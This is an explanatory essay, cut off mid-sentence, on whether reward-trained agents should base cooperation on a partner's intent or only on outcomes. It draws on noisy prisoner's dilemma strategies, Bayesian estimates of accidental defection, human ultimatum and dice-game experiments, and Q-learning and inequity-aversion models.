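# Whether learned agents should condition cooperation on the intent behind others' unfavourable actions

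## The question and the games used to study it

Conditional cooperation is cooperation that depends on how the other party has behaved. Game theorists, biologists and psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly through small games in which each player's payoff depends on what both players do. AI researchers now use the same games to train and test artificial agents. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that agents who want to cooperate need to predict one another. They add that an agent can't observe its partner's strategy directly, so it often helps to look for the causes of the partner's behaviour.

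A shortfall is a result worse for an agent than it would have had if its partner had cooperated or treated it fairly. After a shortfall, the agent most clearly needs a rule for deciding whether to keep cooperating. An outcome-based rule uses only the payoffs the agent received. An intent-based rule depends on what the partner chose, expected or wanted, so it requires an attribution, a judgement of why the partner acted as it did. The question is which kind of rule an agent should follow if its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written instructions.

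### One shortfall, five causes

Ana and Ben work in the same office and review each other's reports. Last month Ana spent an afternoon on Ben's. This Friday her own report is due, his comments have not arrived, and she sends it to the client with errors that he would have caught. Any of five things could have happened:

- A slip. Ben wrote the comments and pressed send, but a network failure stopped the message.
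- An unforeseen side effect. Ben deleted an old shared folder to free up space, unaware that it held his comments on Ana's report.
- Inability. Ben spent the week in hospital.
- Obedience to a rule. The firm had barred Ben's team from reading that client's files during an audit, and he complied.
- Deliberate exploitation. Ben had the time, went home early, and counted on Ana to review his next report anyway, as she had before.

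*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar) uses an example similar to the failed message to explain noise, its term for a difference between the result someone intended for a partner and the result the partner got.

Ana's loss is the same in all five cases, so an outcome-based rule would have her treat Ben the same way after each. But the chance of another loss depends on the cause. A network failure one Friday has little bearing on what happens the next. Illness can last for weeks, and the audit rule will bind Ben until the audit ends, so in either case Ana may do well to find another reviewer in the meantime without holding anything against him. If Ben is exploiting her, he will probably continue for as long as he benefits.

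*Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) presents a model of how people assign blame that can be used to order such cases. An observer notices that an event broke a norm, establishes that an agent caused it, and decides whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer weighs the agent's reasons, so Ben is excused if he had to obey a rule but not if he wanted a free afternoon. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the result and whether the agent could have, which depends on both foresight and physical ability. Ben could do nothing when he was in hospital, but when he had the folder he could perhaps have looked inside it first, so on this model he gets some of the blame even though he meant no harm.

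### Meaning to do it and meaning to harm

"On purpose" can describe an act or its effects. Ben deleted the folder on purpose without meaning to hurt Ana. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a formal test that separates the two. In its simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

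Their example is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy someone else's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The test gives a result for Ben that may seem lenient. Even if Ben is an exploiter, what he wants is a free afternoon. He would still have gone home early if Ana's report were certain to go out with errors whatever he did, so the errors were not part of his aim. The result would be different for a rival who wanted Ana to lose the client, because a rival who knew the report would fail anyway would have had no reason to skip the review.

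The law uses a different test. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), it counts a side effect as intended if it was extremely likely, whether or not anyone desired it, and excludes results that the agent did not foresee. By that standard, the man with the garage meant to destroy the car, and Ben the exploiter meant Ana's loss if he was nearly certain of it. Awkwardly, the same is true of Ben the rule-follower, but Ben with the folder did not mean her loss. "Meant to do it" covers the folder, the audit rule and the early Friday, while "meant to harm" covers none of the five cases on the strict test and one or two on the legal test.

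### What an agent learns from reward

Ana can ring Ben and ask, but an agent trained by reward usually has less information. In reinforcement learning, the standard method, the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes actions that led to more reward over time more likely. The agent learns a policy, which maps situations to actions, or a value function, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Some agents also learn an explicit model of the world.

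An agent that receives a reward of 0 cannot tell from the reward alone whether its partner made a mistake or exploited it. It can respond differently to the two cases only if something else in its observations or memory differs between them, and training will favour the distinction only if acting on it earns more reward. Dafoe and colleagues would count such a learned sensitivity as understanding even if it is implicit in the agent's strategy, with no explicit representation of the partner's beliefs or wishes.

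### The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects), yet both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Repeating the game changes this calculation, because players can respond in later rounds to what their partner did earlier.

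The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a lasting convention. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) reports them for a 2005 programming competition, and *Skill Issue* (2026) uses them to test language models, which exchange messages before each of ten rounds.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say 10 coins, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, the sum is divided as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. Refusing 2 coins out of 10 costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8, so it is a form of retaliation, which includes both defecting against a partner and paying to reduce its payoff.

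The two games differ in what a player cannot observe. In a noisy prisoner's dilemma, a player sees an action but cannot be sure that the partner chose it. In the ultimatum game, the responder sees the exact offer but does not know the motive behind it. The proposer may have chosen to offer 2 coins from the whole range of possible offers, or with 0 as the only alternative, or a computer may have drawn the number. Experimenters can change these circumstances while keeping the offer at 2 coins, which makes the game convenient for testing whether people react to more than the money.

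### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

The best-known rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, it won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is an outcome-based rule, because a player who got 5 or 3 points knows that the partner cooperated, and a player who got 1 or 0 knows that it defected.

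With execution noise, each chosen action has a small probability ε of turning into its opposite before it takes effect. Au and Nau distinguish this from misperception, which would leave the payoffs unchanged. Under execution noise, the altered action determines the payoffs, and the partner cannot tell it from a chosen one. Suppose Ana and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and noise flips Ana's action in round 3.

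| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects (slip) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 4 Ben copies Ana's defection while Ana copies his earlier cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another slip can end the alternation. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting, at 1 point each a round, until there is another slip.

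The long-run average follows from how often the pair moves between these three conditions. When both are cooperating, a slip by either one starts the alternation, which happens with a probability of about 2ε per round. The same holds when both are defecting. During the alternation, one player's slip leads to mutual cooperation and the other's to mutual defection, each with a probability of about ε. Over a long game the moves in and out of each condition must balance, so the pair spends twice as much time alternating as cooperating, and twice as much alternating as defecting. The shares are one half, one quarter and one quarter:

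¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

An exact calculation gives the pair the same long-run average payoff for any noise level ε between 0 and ½. This is the mean of the four payoffs, which two players tossing coins would also earn. Lower noise only delays the loss, since the pair can expect about 50 rounds before the first slip at ε = 0.01 and about 500 at ε = 0.001. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that the performance of tit-for-tat drops drastically at arbitrarily low noise.

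Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. A player of generous tit-for-tat, as others later named it, answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection, meaning that it cooperates anyway, with some fixed probability g. Too high a g invites exploitation, and two simple checks show where the danger starts. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g, so it breaks even at g = 1/3. A partner who always defects gets 5 points with probability g and 1 point otherwise, which matches the 3 points of mutual cooperation at g = 1/2. Molander's formula takes the smaller value, one third. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 25 per cent for these payoffs, but the formula it gives yields one third.)

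*Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* (2017) sets out a method that can be used to calculate how much this recovers. It incorporates the noise into each player's probabilities of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection. The method gives two generous players with g = 1/3 an average of about 2.97 points a round at ε = 0.01 and about 2.74 at ε = 0.10. The benefit does not extend to every noise level, because as ε approaches ½ an action reveals almost nothing about the player who chose it, and always defecting becomes the best reply.

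Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list two other remedies. One is contrition, in which a player who knows that its own defection was a slip accepts the partner's retaliation without retaliating in turn, so the cycle stops. The other is the Pavlov strategy, which repeats its action after scoring 5 or 3 points and switches after 1 or 0. After a slip, two Pavlov players defect together once and then return to cooperation. However, *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that Pavlov is vulnerable to partners who always defect.

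None of these remedies involves estimating why the partner defected. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of all defections, whether accidental or deliberate. Against a partner who always defects, it earns about 0.67 points a round, while plain tit-for-tat earns about 1.

### How likely is it that a defection was a slip?

An intent-based rule needs that estimate. Let p be the probability, before the round, that the partner means to cooperate. The partner can defect in two ways: it means to cooperate and slips, with probability pε, or it means to defect and succeeds, with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that an observed defection was a slip is

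pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε))

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) uses this formula as the one-round case of a method that weighs evidence over several rounds. If ε = 0.10, a trusted partner with p = 0.95 means to cooperate in 950 of 1,000 rounds and slips in 95 of those. It means to defect in the other 50 and succeeds in 45. Slips therefore account for 95 of the 140 observed defections, or about 0.68. If p = 0.80, there are 80 slips and 180 deliberate defections, so the share of slips falls to about 0.31 and an observed defection is probably deliberate.

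The share exceeds one half only if p is greater than 1 − ε, that is, if slips are more common than intended defections. When slips are rarer, an agent therefore needs more trust in its partner to justify forgiveness on these grounds. At ε = 0.01, the partner with p = 0.95 no longer meets this condition, because only about 16 per cent of its defections are slips.

Much therefore depends on p, which has to be learned from experience. Au and Nau retell a British officer's story from the trenches of the First World War. After a salvo broke an informal peace, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the apology convinced the British because it fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour. The British would have had little reason to believe the same apology from a unit that had been shooting all week.

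Even with a correct probability, the agent must weigh two possible mistakes with different consequences. It may retaliate against a slip, which can set off the long alternation in the table if the partner plays tit-for-tat. Or it may forgive exploitation, which earns it 0 points instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting, and gives the partner 5 points and a reason to try again. Au and Nau judged retaliating too soon to be the greater risk, because tolerating a few defections loses a few points, while players rarely recover from mutual defection. That holds for a partner who wants to cooperate, but one who has found that accidents go unpunished can pass off repeated defections as accidents, so that the agent loses those few points every round.

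The cut-off of one half is right only if the two errors are equally bad. If retaliating against a slip is three times as bad as forgiving exploitation, the agent should forgive whenever the chance of a slip exceeds one quarter, so it should forgive the partner with p = 0.80, for whom that chance is 0.31. If forgiving exploitation is three times as bad as retaliating against a slip, the cut-off rises to three quarters, and the agent should not forgive even the partner with p = 0.95.

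## How people respond when an unfair outcome was or was not intended

Economists and psychologists have studied how people respond to unfair outcomes by holding the payoff fixed and varying the choice that produced it. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) did this with a simplified ultimatum game. The proposer had 10 points to divide and only two offers to choose from. One offer was always 8/2, with 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other offer differed across four games, and in one of them it was also 8/2, so the proposer had no real choice. Each of 45 responders decided in advance whether to accept each offer.

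| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44.4% |
| 2/8 | 26.7% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 18.0% |
| 10/0 | 8.9% |

People rejected the offer five times as often when the proposer had passed over an equal split as when the proposer's only alternative was to take everything. The payoffs at stake were the same in every game, so anyone who followed an outcome-based rule would have given the same answer in all four.

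Bad intent doesn't explain the rejections in the last two rows. A proposer who can only offer 8/2 has shown no ill will, and one who chooses 8/2 over 10/0 has been as generous as the game allows. Yet 18 and 9 per cent of responders, respectively, gave up 2 points to cancel the deal, so they seem to have objected to the unequal split itself. With 45 responders, the smaller differences are uncertain (27 and 18 per cent differ by four people), but the difference between 44 and 9 per cent is large enough to be reliable.

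The weight people give to outcomes relative to intentions may shift with age. In *Outcomes versus intentions*, Sutter ran ultimatum games with children, teenagers and university students. All three groups reacted to the proposer's perceived intentions, but the children and teenagers rejected unequal offers much more often than the students.

### Intention in the economists' models

Some economic models of fairness consider only payoffs. In models of inequity aversion, for example, people dislike earning less or more than others, so an 8/2 split is equally unattractive in all four games. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which a player also cares about what the partner was trying to do. *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) extended the idea to games in which players take turns.

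In their version, an action's kindness is the payoff the actor expects it to give the other player, minus the midpoint between the most and the least the actor could have given. Each player then tries to maximise

own payoff + Y × (own kindness to the partner) × (partner's perceived kindness)

where Y measures how much the player cares about reciprocity. The product is positive when both kindnesses have the same sign, so a player gains by answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness.

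Suppose the proposer expects the responder to accept either offer. If the alternative to 8/2 is 5/5, the midpoint of the responder's two possible payoffs is 3.5, so an offer of 2 has a kindness of −1.5. Rejecting it takes 8 points from the proposer, which is worth 8 × 1.5 × Y = 12Y to the responder, but loses the responder's own 2 points. The responder should therefore reject if Y is above 1/6. The kindness of 8/2 is 0 if there is no alternative and +1 if the alternative is 10/0, so nobody should reject it in either of those games.

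The model therefore gets the contrast between 5/5 and 10/0 right, but it doesn't explain the 18 and 9 per cent who rejected anyway. It also wrongly predicts more rejections when the alternative is 2/8 than when it is 5/5, because with 2/8 the midpoint is 5 and the kindness is −3. Rabin's formula divides by the range of possible payoffs, which makes the kindness −½ in both games. Responders actually rejected much less often when the alternative was 2/8, presumably because few people expect a proposer to keep 2 points and give away 8.

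*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) combines the two approaches. It multiplies the gap between the players' payoffs by a factor for how deliberate the offer was. The factor is 1 when the offer was fully intentional and lower when the proposer had no reasonable alternative. The lower value differs between people, and someone for whom it is above zero may refuse even a forced 8/2 offer. This kind of model also explained the results best in *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008), where players could give to or take from each other. When dice determined the first move instead of a person, 30 per cent of subjects stopped reciprocating altogether.

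Responders in the four small games may not have been judging motives. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews an experiment by the economist John List in which people with $10 could give up to $5 to someone who had $5. About 70 per cent gave something. When List added the option of taking a dollar, the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20 per cent took the dollar. These people had no partner's behaviour to interpret. The extra option seems to have changed what they considered decent, and a 5/5 alternative could have made 8/2 look worse in the same way. The dice experiment is less open to this objection because Falk and colleagues gave both groups of subjects the same possible moves and the same information about how often each occurred.

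Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, model rejections in the ultimatum game without using intentions. They explain rejections by spite and a moral habit of asking what would happen if others acted as one does oneself. A person with this habit is reluctant to reject an offer they would have made. In the games with restricted offers, responders who reason this way could reject 8/2 most often when the alternative is 5/5, because many of them would have chosen the equal split, and less often when 8/2 is the only possible offer. An agent might therefore reproduce much of the human pattern by comparing its partner's action with what it would have done, without estimating what the partner wanted.

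### When a die sets the split

In the games described so far, a proposer who chose 8/2 always got 8/2. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) reports a game in which the result could differ from what the player intended. One player, the allocator, divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The selfish die gave the allocator everything on a 1, 2, 3 or 4, split the money equally on a 5, and gave the responder everything on a 6. The fair die usually produced an equal split and the generous die usually gave everything to the responder, but any die could produce any of the three results.

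The responder could then raise or lower the allocator's payoff by up to $9, at no personal cost. The experimenters carried out only one response in ten, and told both players so, to make it more believable that an allocator who picked a fair die meant well.

Thirty responders each stated in advance what they would do for all nine combinations of die and result. Eleven responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the die, and 5 gave the allocator $9 whatever happened. Nobody responded only to the die, which is the pattern a purely intention-based model would predict. On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an equal split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. Confusion about the dice is unlikely to explain this, because when responders guessed which die the allocator would pick, 28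 of the 30 explained their guess by the die's most probable result.

Dislike of inequality accounts for about half of the $4.29. In another 30 pairs, the allocator had to roll a single die that gave each result an equal chance, and a selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when the allocator had chosen the die. Cushman and colleagues attribute this part to control, meaning that people hold others accountable for bad results those others partly controlled, even results they had tried to avoid. The effects of intention, inequality and control add up to roughly $5.80, close to the $5.77 difference between responses to selfish and equal splits in a final 30 pairs, where allocators named the split they wanted.

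This makes the ultimatum game results harder to interpret. A proposer with no alternative has neither a bad intention nor control over the offer, and responders could reject fewer unfair offers for either reason. Cushman and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of free and forced choices did not separate the two explanations.

Responders gave about $2.50 more after a generous result than after an equal split, and neither the choice of the generous die nor the allocator's control made a significant difference.

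### A repeated game with visible intentions

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (*It's the thought that counts*, 2015) found almost the opposite in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted eight rounds on average, and each chosen action had a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite. Cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 3 points in the low-return version and 8 in the high-return version.

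Of the 338 participants, 84 saw both the action their partner had chosen and the action that took effect. Others either saw only the action that took effect or played without noise. The table gives the percentage of decisions in the last four games of a session that were decisions to cooperate.

| Version | Noise, intentions visible | Noise, intentions hidden | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return | 60% | 32% | 49% |
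| High return | 75% | 59% | 78% |

Showing people their partner's intentions restored about as much cooperation as removing the noise did. When the partner's choice differed from the resulting action, the player's next decision matched the choice 82 per cent of the time.

To find out which rules people were following, Rand and colleagues estimated the mixture of 17 candidate strategies that best fitted the decisions. Strategies that ignored outcomes made up 77 per cent of the mixture in the low-return game and 69 per cent in the high-return game. These figures include always cooperating and always defecting, which ignore intentions too. Without them, strategies that depended on intentions alone accounted for about 55 and 52 per cent.

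In a repeated game, a player who cares only about points has good reason to forgive a partner's slips. If slips occur at a fixed rate, a slip doesn't help predict what the partner will choose next, and threatening retaliation can't prevent another. Retaliating only endangers the cooperation that both players benefit from. In a game played once, there is no later cooperation to protect, so a player who cares only about money has no reason to consider intentions.

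The minority who also used outcomes did so differently in the two versions of the game. In the low-return game, an estimated 15 per cent followed a punitive strategy. They counted a round against their partner if the partner had chosen to defect or had defected by accident, and they retaliated after two such rounds in a row. In the high-return game, about 19 per cent followed a tolerant version of tit-for-tat. They defected only if the partner had both chosen to defect and actually done so, so they did not punish a partner who chose to defect but cooperated by accident.

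Tolerance makes sense when cooperation is worth a lot, because it gives the partner another chance to cooperate. Rand and colleagues find the punitive strategy more surprising and offer two possible reasons for it. A player who hates to fall behind may want to punish even an accident, and risks less by doing so when cooperation is worth little. Or the player may fear that a partner who defected by accident will expect to be misunderstood and start defecting. The evidence for tolerance is weaker than the evidence for punitiveness, because in the high-return game people cooperated 36 per cent of the time after an attempted defection that failed and 28 per cent after one that succeeded, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

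People did not learn to disregard outcomes with practice. The estimated share of strategies that used both intentions and outcomes rose between the first four and the last four games, from 9 to 19 per cent in the low-return version and from 4 to 19 per cent in the high-return version.

### Why accidents mattered more in the dice game

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is that Cushman's players met once and Rand's met repeatedly. Rand and colleagues suggest that people learn to attend to intentions in repeated dealings, where doing so benefits them, and then carry the habit over, more weakly, to single encounters. But Cushman and colleagues also explain their result by habits from repeated dealings. They argue that in ordinary life, punishing an accident can teach someone to be more careful, and judging by results guards against people who lie about their motives. If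 repeated dealings can encourage both habits, repetition alone does not explain why intentions mattered more in Rand's experiment and results mattered more in Cushman's.

The studies also differed in how the injured player could respond. Cushman's responders could change the allocator's payoff, while Rand's players could only cooperate or not. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, compared similar responses in a dice game with 117 participants. The roller divided $4 using either a selfish die or a fair one. The selfish die had a 2/3 chance of giving the roller everything and a 1/3 chance of splitting the money equally, and the fair die reversed those odds. Responders in one group could raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $2, while those in the other could play another round with the same roller or switch to a new one.

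Fourteen of the 31 responders who could reward or punish took account of the die chosen, and 14 took account of the result (some used both). Among the 31 who could leave, 24 took account of the die and only 8 of the result. Martin and Cushman argue that punishment serves to change a partner's behaviour, while the decision to stay depends on how the partner is likely to behave next, which intentions predict better than results do. They suggest that people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma treat defection as a way to withdraw from a bad partner, which would explain why they mostly respond to intentions.

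This is plausible, but the experiment varied more than the type of response. Only the responders who could leave, not those who could punish, had another round ahead of them. When Martin and Cushman piloted a version with punishment and a second round, responders almost stopped rewarding and punishing, and participants explained that they feared retaliation. The difference in attention to results also depends on the analysis. It is large if people who responded identically in every case are excluded. If they are included, it is statistically significant only after adding the rollers' answers about what they would have done as responders.

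How the noise is described may also matter. Cushman's allocators rolled a die, whereas Rand's players read that an error had changed the action someone chose. Rand and colleagues tested both wordings on 96 people online, who rated how intentional a bad result was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.33 when the instructions described a lottery and 2.27 when they described an error. A person who picks a lottery seems to keep some responsibility for its result, even if the odds are the same.

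### When players can say what they meant

In Rand's experiment, the experimenters showed players their partner's true choice, so players did not have to trust the partner. In most settings, a partner can only claim to have meant well. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied this in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* by letting participants in a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma send a message, true or false, stating their intended action. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally.

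The messages increased cooperation when the returns from cooperating were high and reduced it when the returns were low. Arechar and colleagues conclude that such messages help only if people already have a selfish reason to cooperate. The low-return result contrasts with Rand's, where seeing the true intentions raised cooperation from 32 to 60 per cent. Information about intentions can apparently help or harm cooperation, depending on whether people can rely on it.

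The formula for the probability of a slip shows how much lying an agent can tolerate. The earlier partner defected 80 times by accident and 180 times deliberately in 1,000 rounds. Suppose it always reports accidents truthfully. If it also claims an accident after one in five of its deliberate defections, it makes 36 false claims, and the probability that a claim is true is 80/116, or about 0.69. If it lies after half of them, the probability falls to 80/170, or 0.47. If it lies after all of them, the probability is 80/260, or 0.31, the same as without any message.

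If an agent reliably forgives partners who claim good intentions, a selfish partner has an incentive to make that claim after every defection, and the claims are then no longer useful evidence of intent.

### Using the results to design an agent

Some of these findings show which strategies earn more, so they can guide an agent whether its partner is a person or a machine. Rand and colleagues calculated what each strategy would earn against their estimated mix of strategies. With intentions visible, tit-for-tat based on the partner's choices would earn 5.5 points per game in the low-return version, compared with 4.6 for ordinary tit-for-tat and 4.1 for always defecting. In the high-return version, the figures were 37.7, 33.6 and 19.1, in the same order. A reward-trained agent in such a population would have an incentive to learn the intent-based rule if it could observe its partners' chosen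 actions.

When intentions were hidden and returns were low, always defecting earned the most. When returns were high, cooperative strategies still did better than defection, and people appear to have compensated for the hidden intentions by considering more past rounds. Only 43 per cent of the cooperative strategies relied on no more than the previous round, compared with 81 per cent when intentions were visible. An agent that cannot observe its partner's choices would similarly need to remember more than one round to tell a possible accident from a run of defections that is probably deliberate.

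Other findings describe human tastes that a designer has no obvious reason to copy. Cushman's responders took off $2.17 for bad luck that the allocator could not control. Capraro and colleagues report that people refuse ultimatum offers more often when the option is called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is called "reducing the proposer's payoff". An agent trained on its own reward would not learn either habit in a one-shot game, where punishing brings it nothing.

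In the dice game, an allocator who meant well but rolled badly fared worse on average than one who meant badly but rolled an equal split. Good intentions will therefore not fully protect an agent from retaliation when its actions misfire, even if the people it deals with know about those intentions.

Punishing accidents that a partner could have helped prevent is harder to classify. In Rand's experiment the error rate was fixed at 1/8, so participants could not learn to make fewer errors, but many real partners can. If Ben deletes shared folders without looking inside, punishing him may make him check next time. An agent that forgives every unintended bad outcome gives its partner no reason to take care, so it may need to estimate both whether the partner intended the outcome and whether the partner could have prevented it.

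## Reward-trained agents that respond only to unequal payoffs

An agent can learn to refuse unfair offers without representing its partner's reasons for making them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Decoding fairness* with two agents that learned to play the ultimatum game by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that situation, with later rewards counting for less. Each of Zheng's agents had two tables, one for proposing and one for responding, and the agents swapped roles every round. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of a sum of 1, and the responder chose one of the same numbers as the least it would accept. The situation was the pair of choices from the previous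 round, so each table had nine rows and three columns.

After each round, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

new Q = (1 − η) × old Q + η × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate η determines how much one round can change the entry, and the discount factor γ determines how heavily later rewards count. Suppose η is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and a responder's entry for holding out for 0.5 is 2. The proposer offers 0.3, so the deal fails and both get nothing. If the best entry in the new situation is 4, the updated entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 4) = 2.16. The responder now values holding out more, even though doing so just earned it nothing.

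### When refusing pays

Fair offers emerged when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, proposers and responders both chose 0.5 about 85 per cent of the time and 0.3 in most other rounds. Agents that quickly overwrote what they had learned or gave little weight to later rewards mostly settled on 0.3.

Whether a responder gains by refusing a low offer depends on how much weight the discount factor γ gives to later rewards. A permanent responder who accepts 0.3 in every round earns a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − γ). If a single refusal leads the proposer to offer 0.5 from then on, the total is 0.5γ/(1 − γ), which is higher if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.9, the responder still gains if it takes up to four refusals in a row to get the higher offer, but at γ = 0.1 even one refusal lowers its total. This calculation is only approximate for agents that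 swap roles, but it fits two of Zheng's results, in which fair and low choices were about equally common when the low offer equalled 0.5γ (0.3 at γ = 0.6 and 0.45 at γ = 0.9).

The simulations reached this point in two stages. The agents first learned to avoid choices that led to failed deals, and after about 60,000 rounds they agreed almost every time. Some responders would then accept 0.3 from proposers who were offering 0.5, and those proposers learned to offer less. When a responder tried holding out for 0.5, the proposer sometimes gave in, and the pair kept splitting equally. Otherwise, the responder went back to accepting 0.3.

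A responder trained in this way refuses low offers because refusing has tended to bring better ones, not because it objects to the proposer's intent. It sets its minimum before it sees the offer, and its table records what both agents chose last time but not why. If a coin chose between offers of 0.3 and 0.5, refusing could not improve the next offer, so a responder trained with the coin would learn to accept both. An observer who saw one agent refuse 0.3 from a partner and another accept it from a coin might conclude that the agents cared about intentions, when they had only learned whether refusing brings better offers.

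The resemblance breaks down when the cause changes but the agent's observations do not. If a coin flip replaced the partner's choice, the responder would keep refusing until it had updated its table enough, and the low learning rate that favours fair offers would slow that update. Zheng's agents also chose at random in 1 per cent of rounds, so a fair proposer offered 0.3 by chance about once in 300 rounds. A responder with a minimum of 0.5 refused those offers just as it would have refused deliberate ones.

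Like people, these responders usually reject very low offers, but that is weak evidence that people learn fairness in the same way. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) caution in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that other learning models may reproduce the same behaviour and that the approach still lacks direct tests with people.

### A reward for equal payoffs

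Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave agents a second reason to refuse by adding a fairness reward r whenever the two payoffs were equal. Each agent kept separate Q-tables for fairness and its own payoff. To choose an action, it added the two tables, weighting fairness by ω and its own payoff by 1 − ω.

Refusing an offer leaves both players with 0, which counts as equal. A responder that refuses 0.3 therefore gains a weighted fairness reward of ωr and loses a weighted payoff of 0.3(1 − ω). If r is 0.2, the immediate gain is larger than the loss when ω is above 0.6.

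This matches what the responders did at higher weights. At ω = 0.5, proposers almost always offered 0.5, and most responders set their minimum at 0.3, so they accepted the occasional low offer that a proposer made at random. Zhang and colleagues call these responders "forgiving". At ω = 0.8, most responders refused such offers. In both cases the low offers were accidental, and the responders had no information about that. They accepted a low offer when the payoff they would lose by refusing it mattered more to them than equality.

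At ω = 0.2, responders mostly refused offers below 0.5, even though refusing brought an immediate loss. The proposers still cared mainly about their own payoff and would have offered less to a responder who accepted less, so refusing was worthwhile for the same reason as in Zheng's simulations.

In another version, the proposer cared only about its payoff and knew only its own last offer, not the responder's minimum. Responders without a fairness reward ended up accepting 0.3, while those with a strong enough fairness reward still obtained 0.5. Whether responders refused strategically, to get better offers, therefore depended on what the proposer could observe. A direct preference for equality made responders refuse even when refusing did not increase their payoff, and the proposers eventually learned to offer more.

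### Envy and guilt in deep reinforcement learning

By then, researchers had been building a dislike of inequality into more complex agents for several years. The best-known example is Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The group, at the AI company DeepMind, adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999. For agent i in a group of N, the utility is

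Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and each sum runs over the other agents j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead and the second how far they are behind. Hughes and colleagues describe α as a crude model of envy and β as a crude model of guilt.

The ultimatum game has only one other player. A responder with α = 0.5 who accepts 2 coins out of 10 is 6 coins behind the proposer, so its utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing gives both players 0 coins and the responder a utility of 0, so it refuses. The calculation is the same whether a person or a coin flip determined the split. This responder accepts any offer of at least 2.5 coins. With α = 5, the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, it would accept only offers above 4.5 coins.

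The original formula applies to games in which everyone is paid at the same time. In a longer game, one agent may earn a reward now and another a few steps later, and comparing them moment by moment would show large gaps that mean nothing. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards, running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

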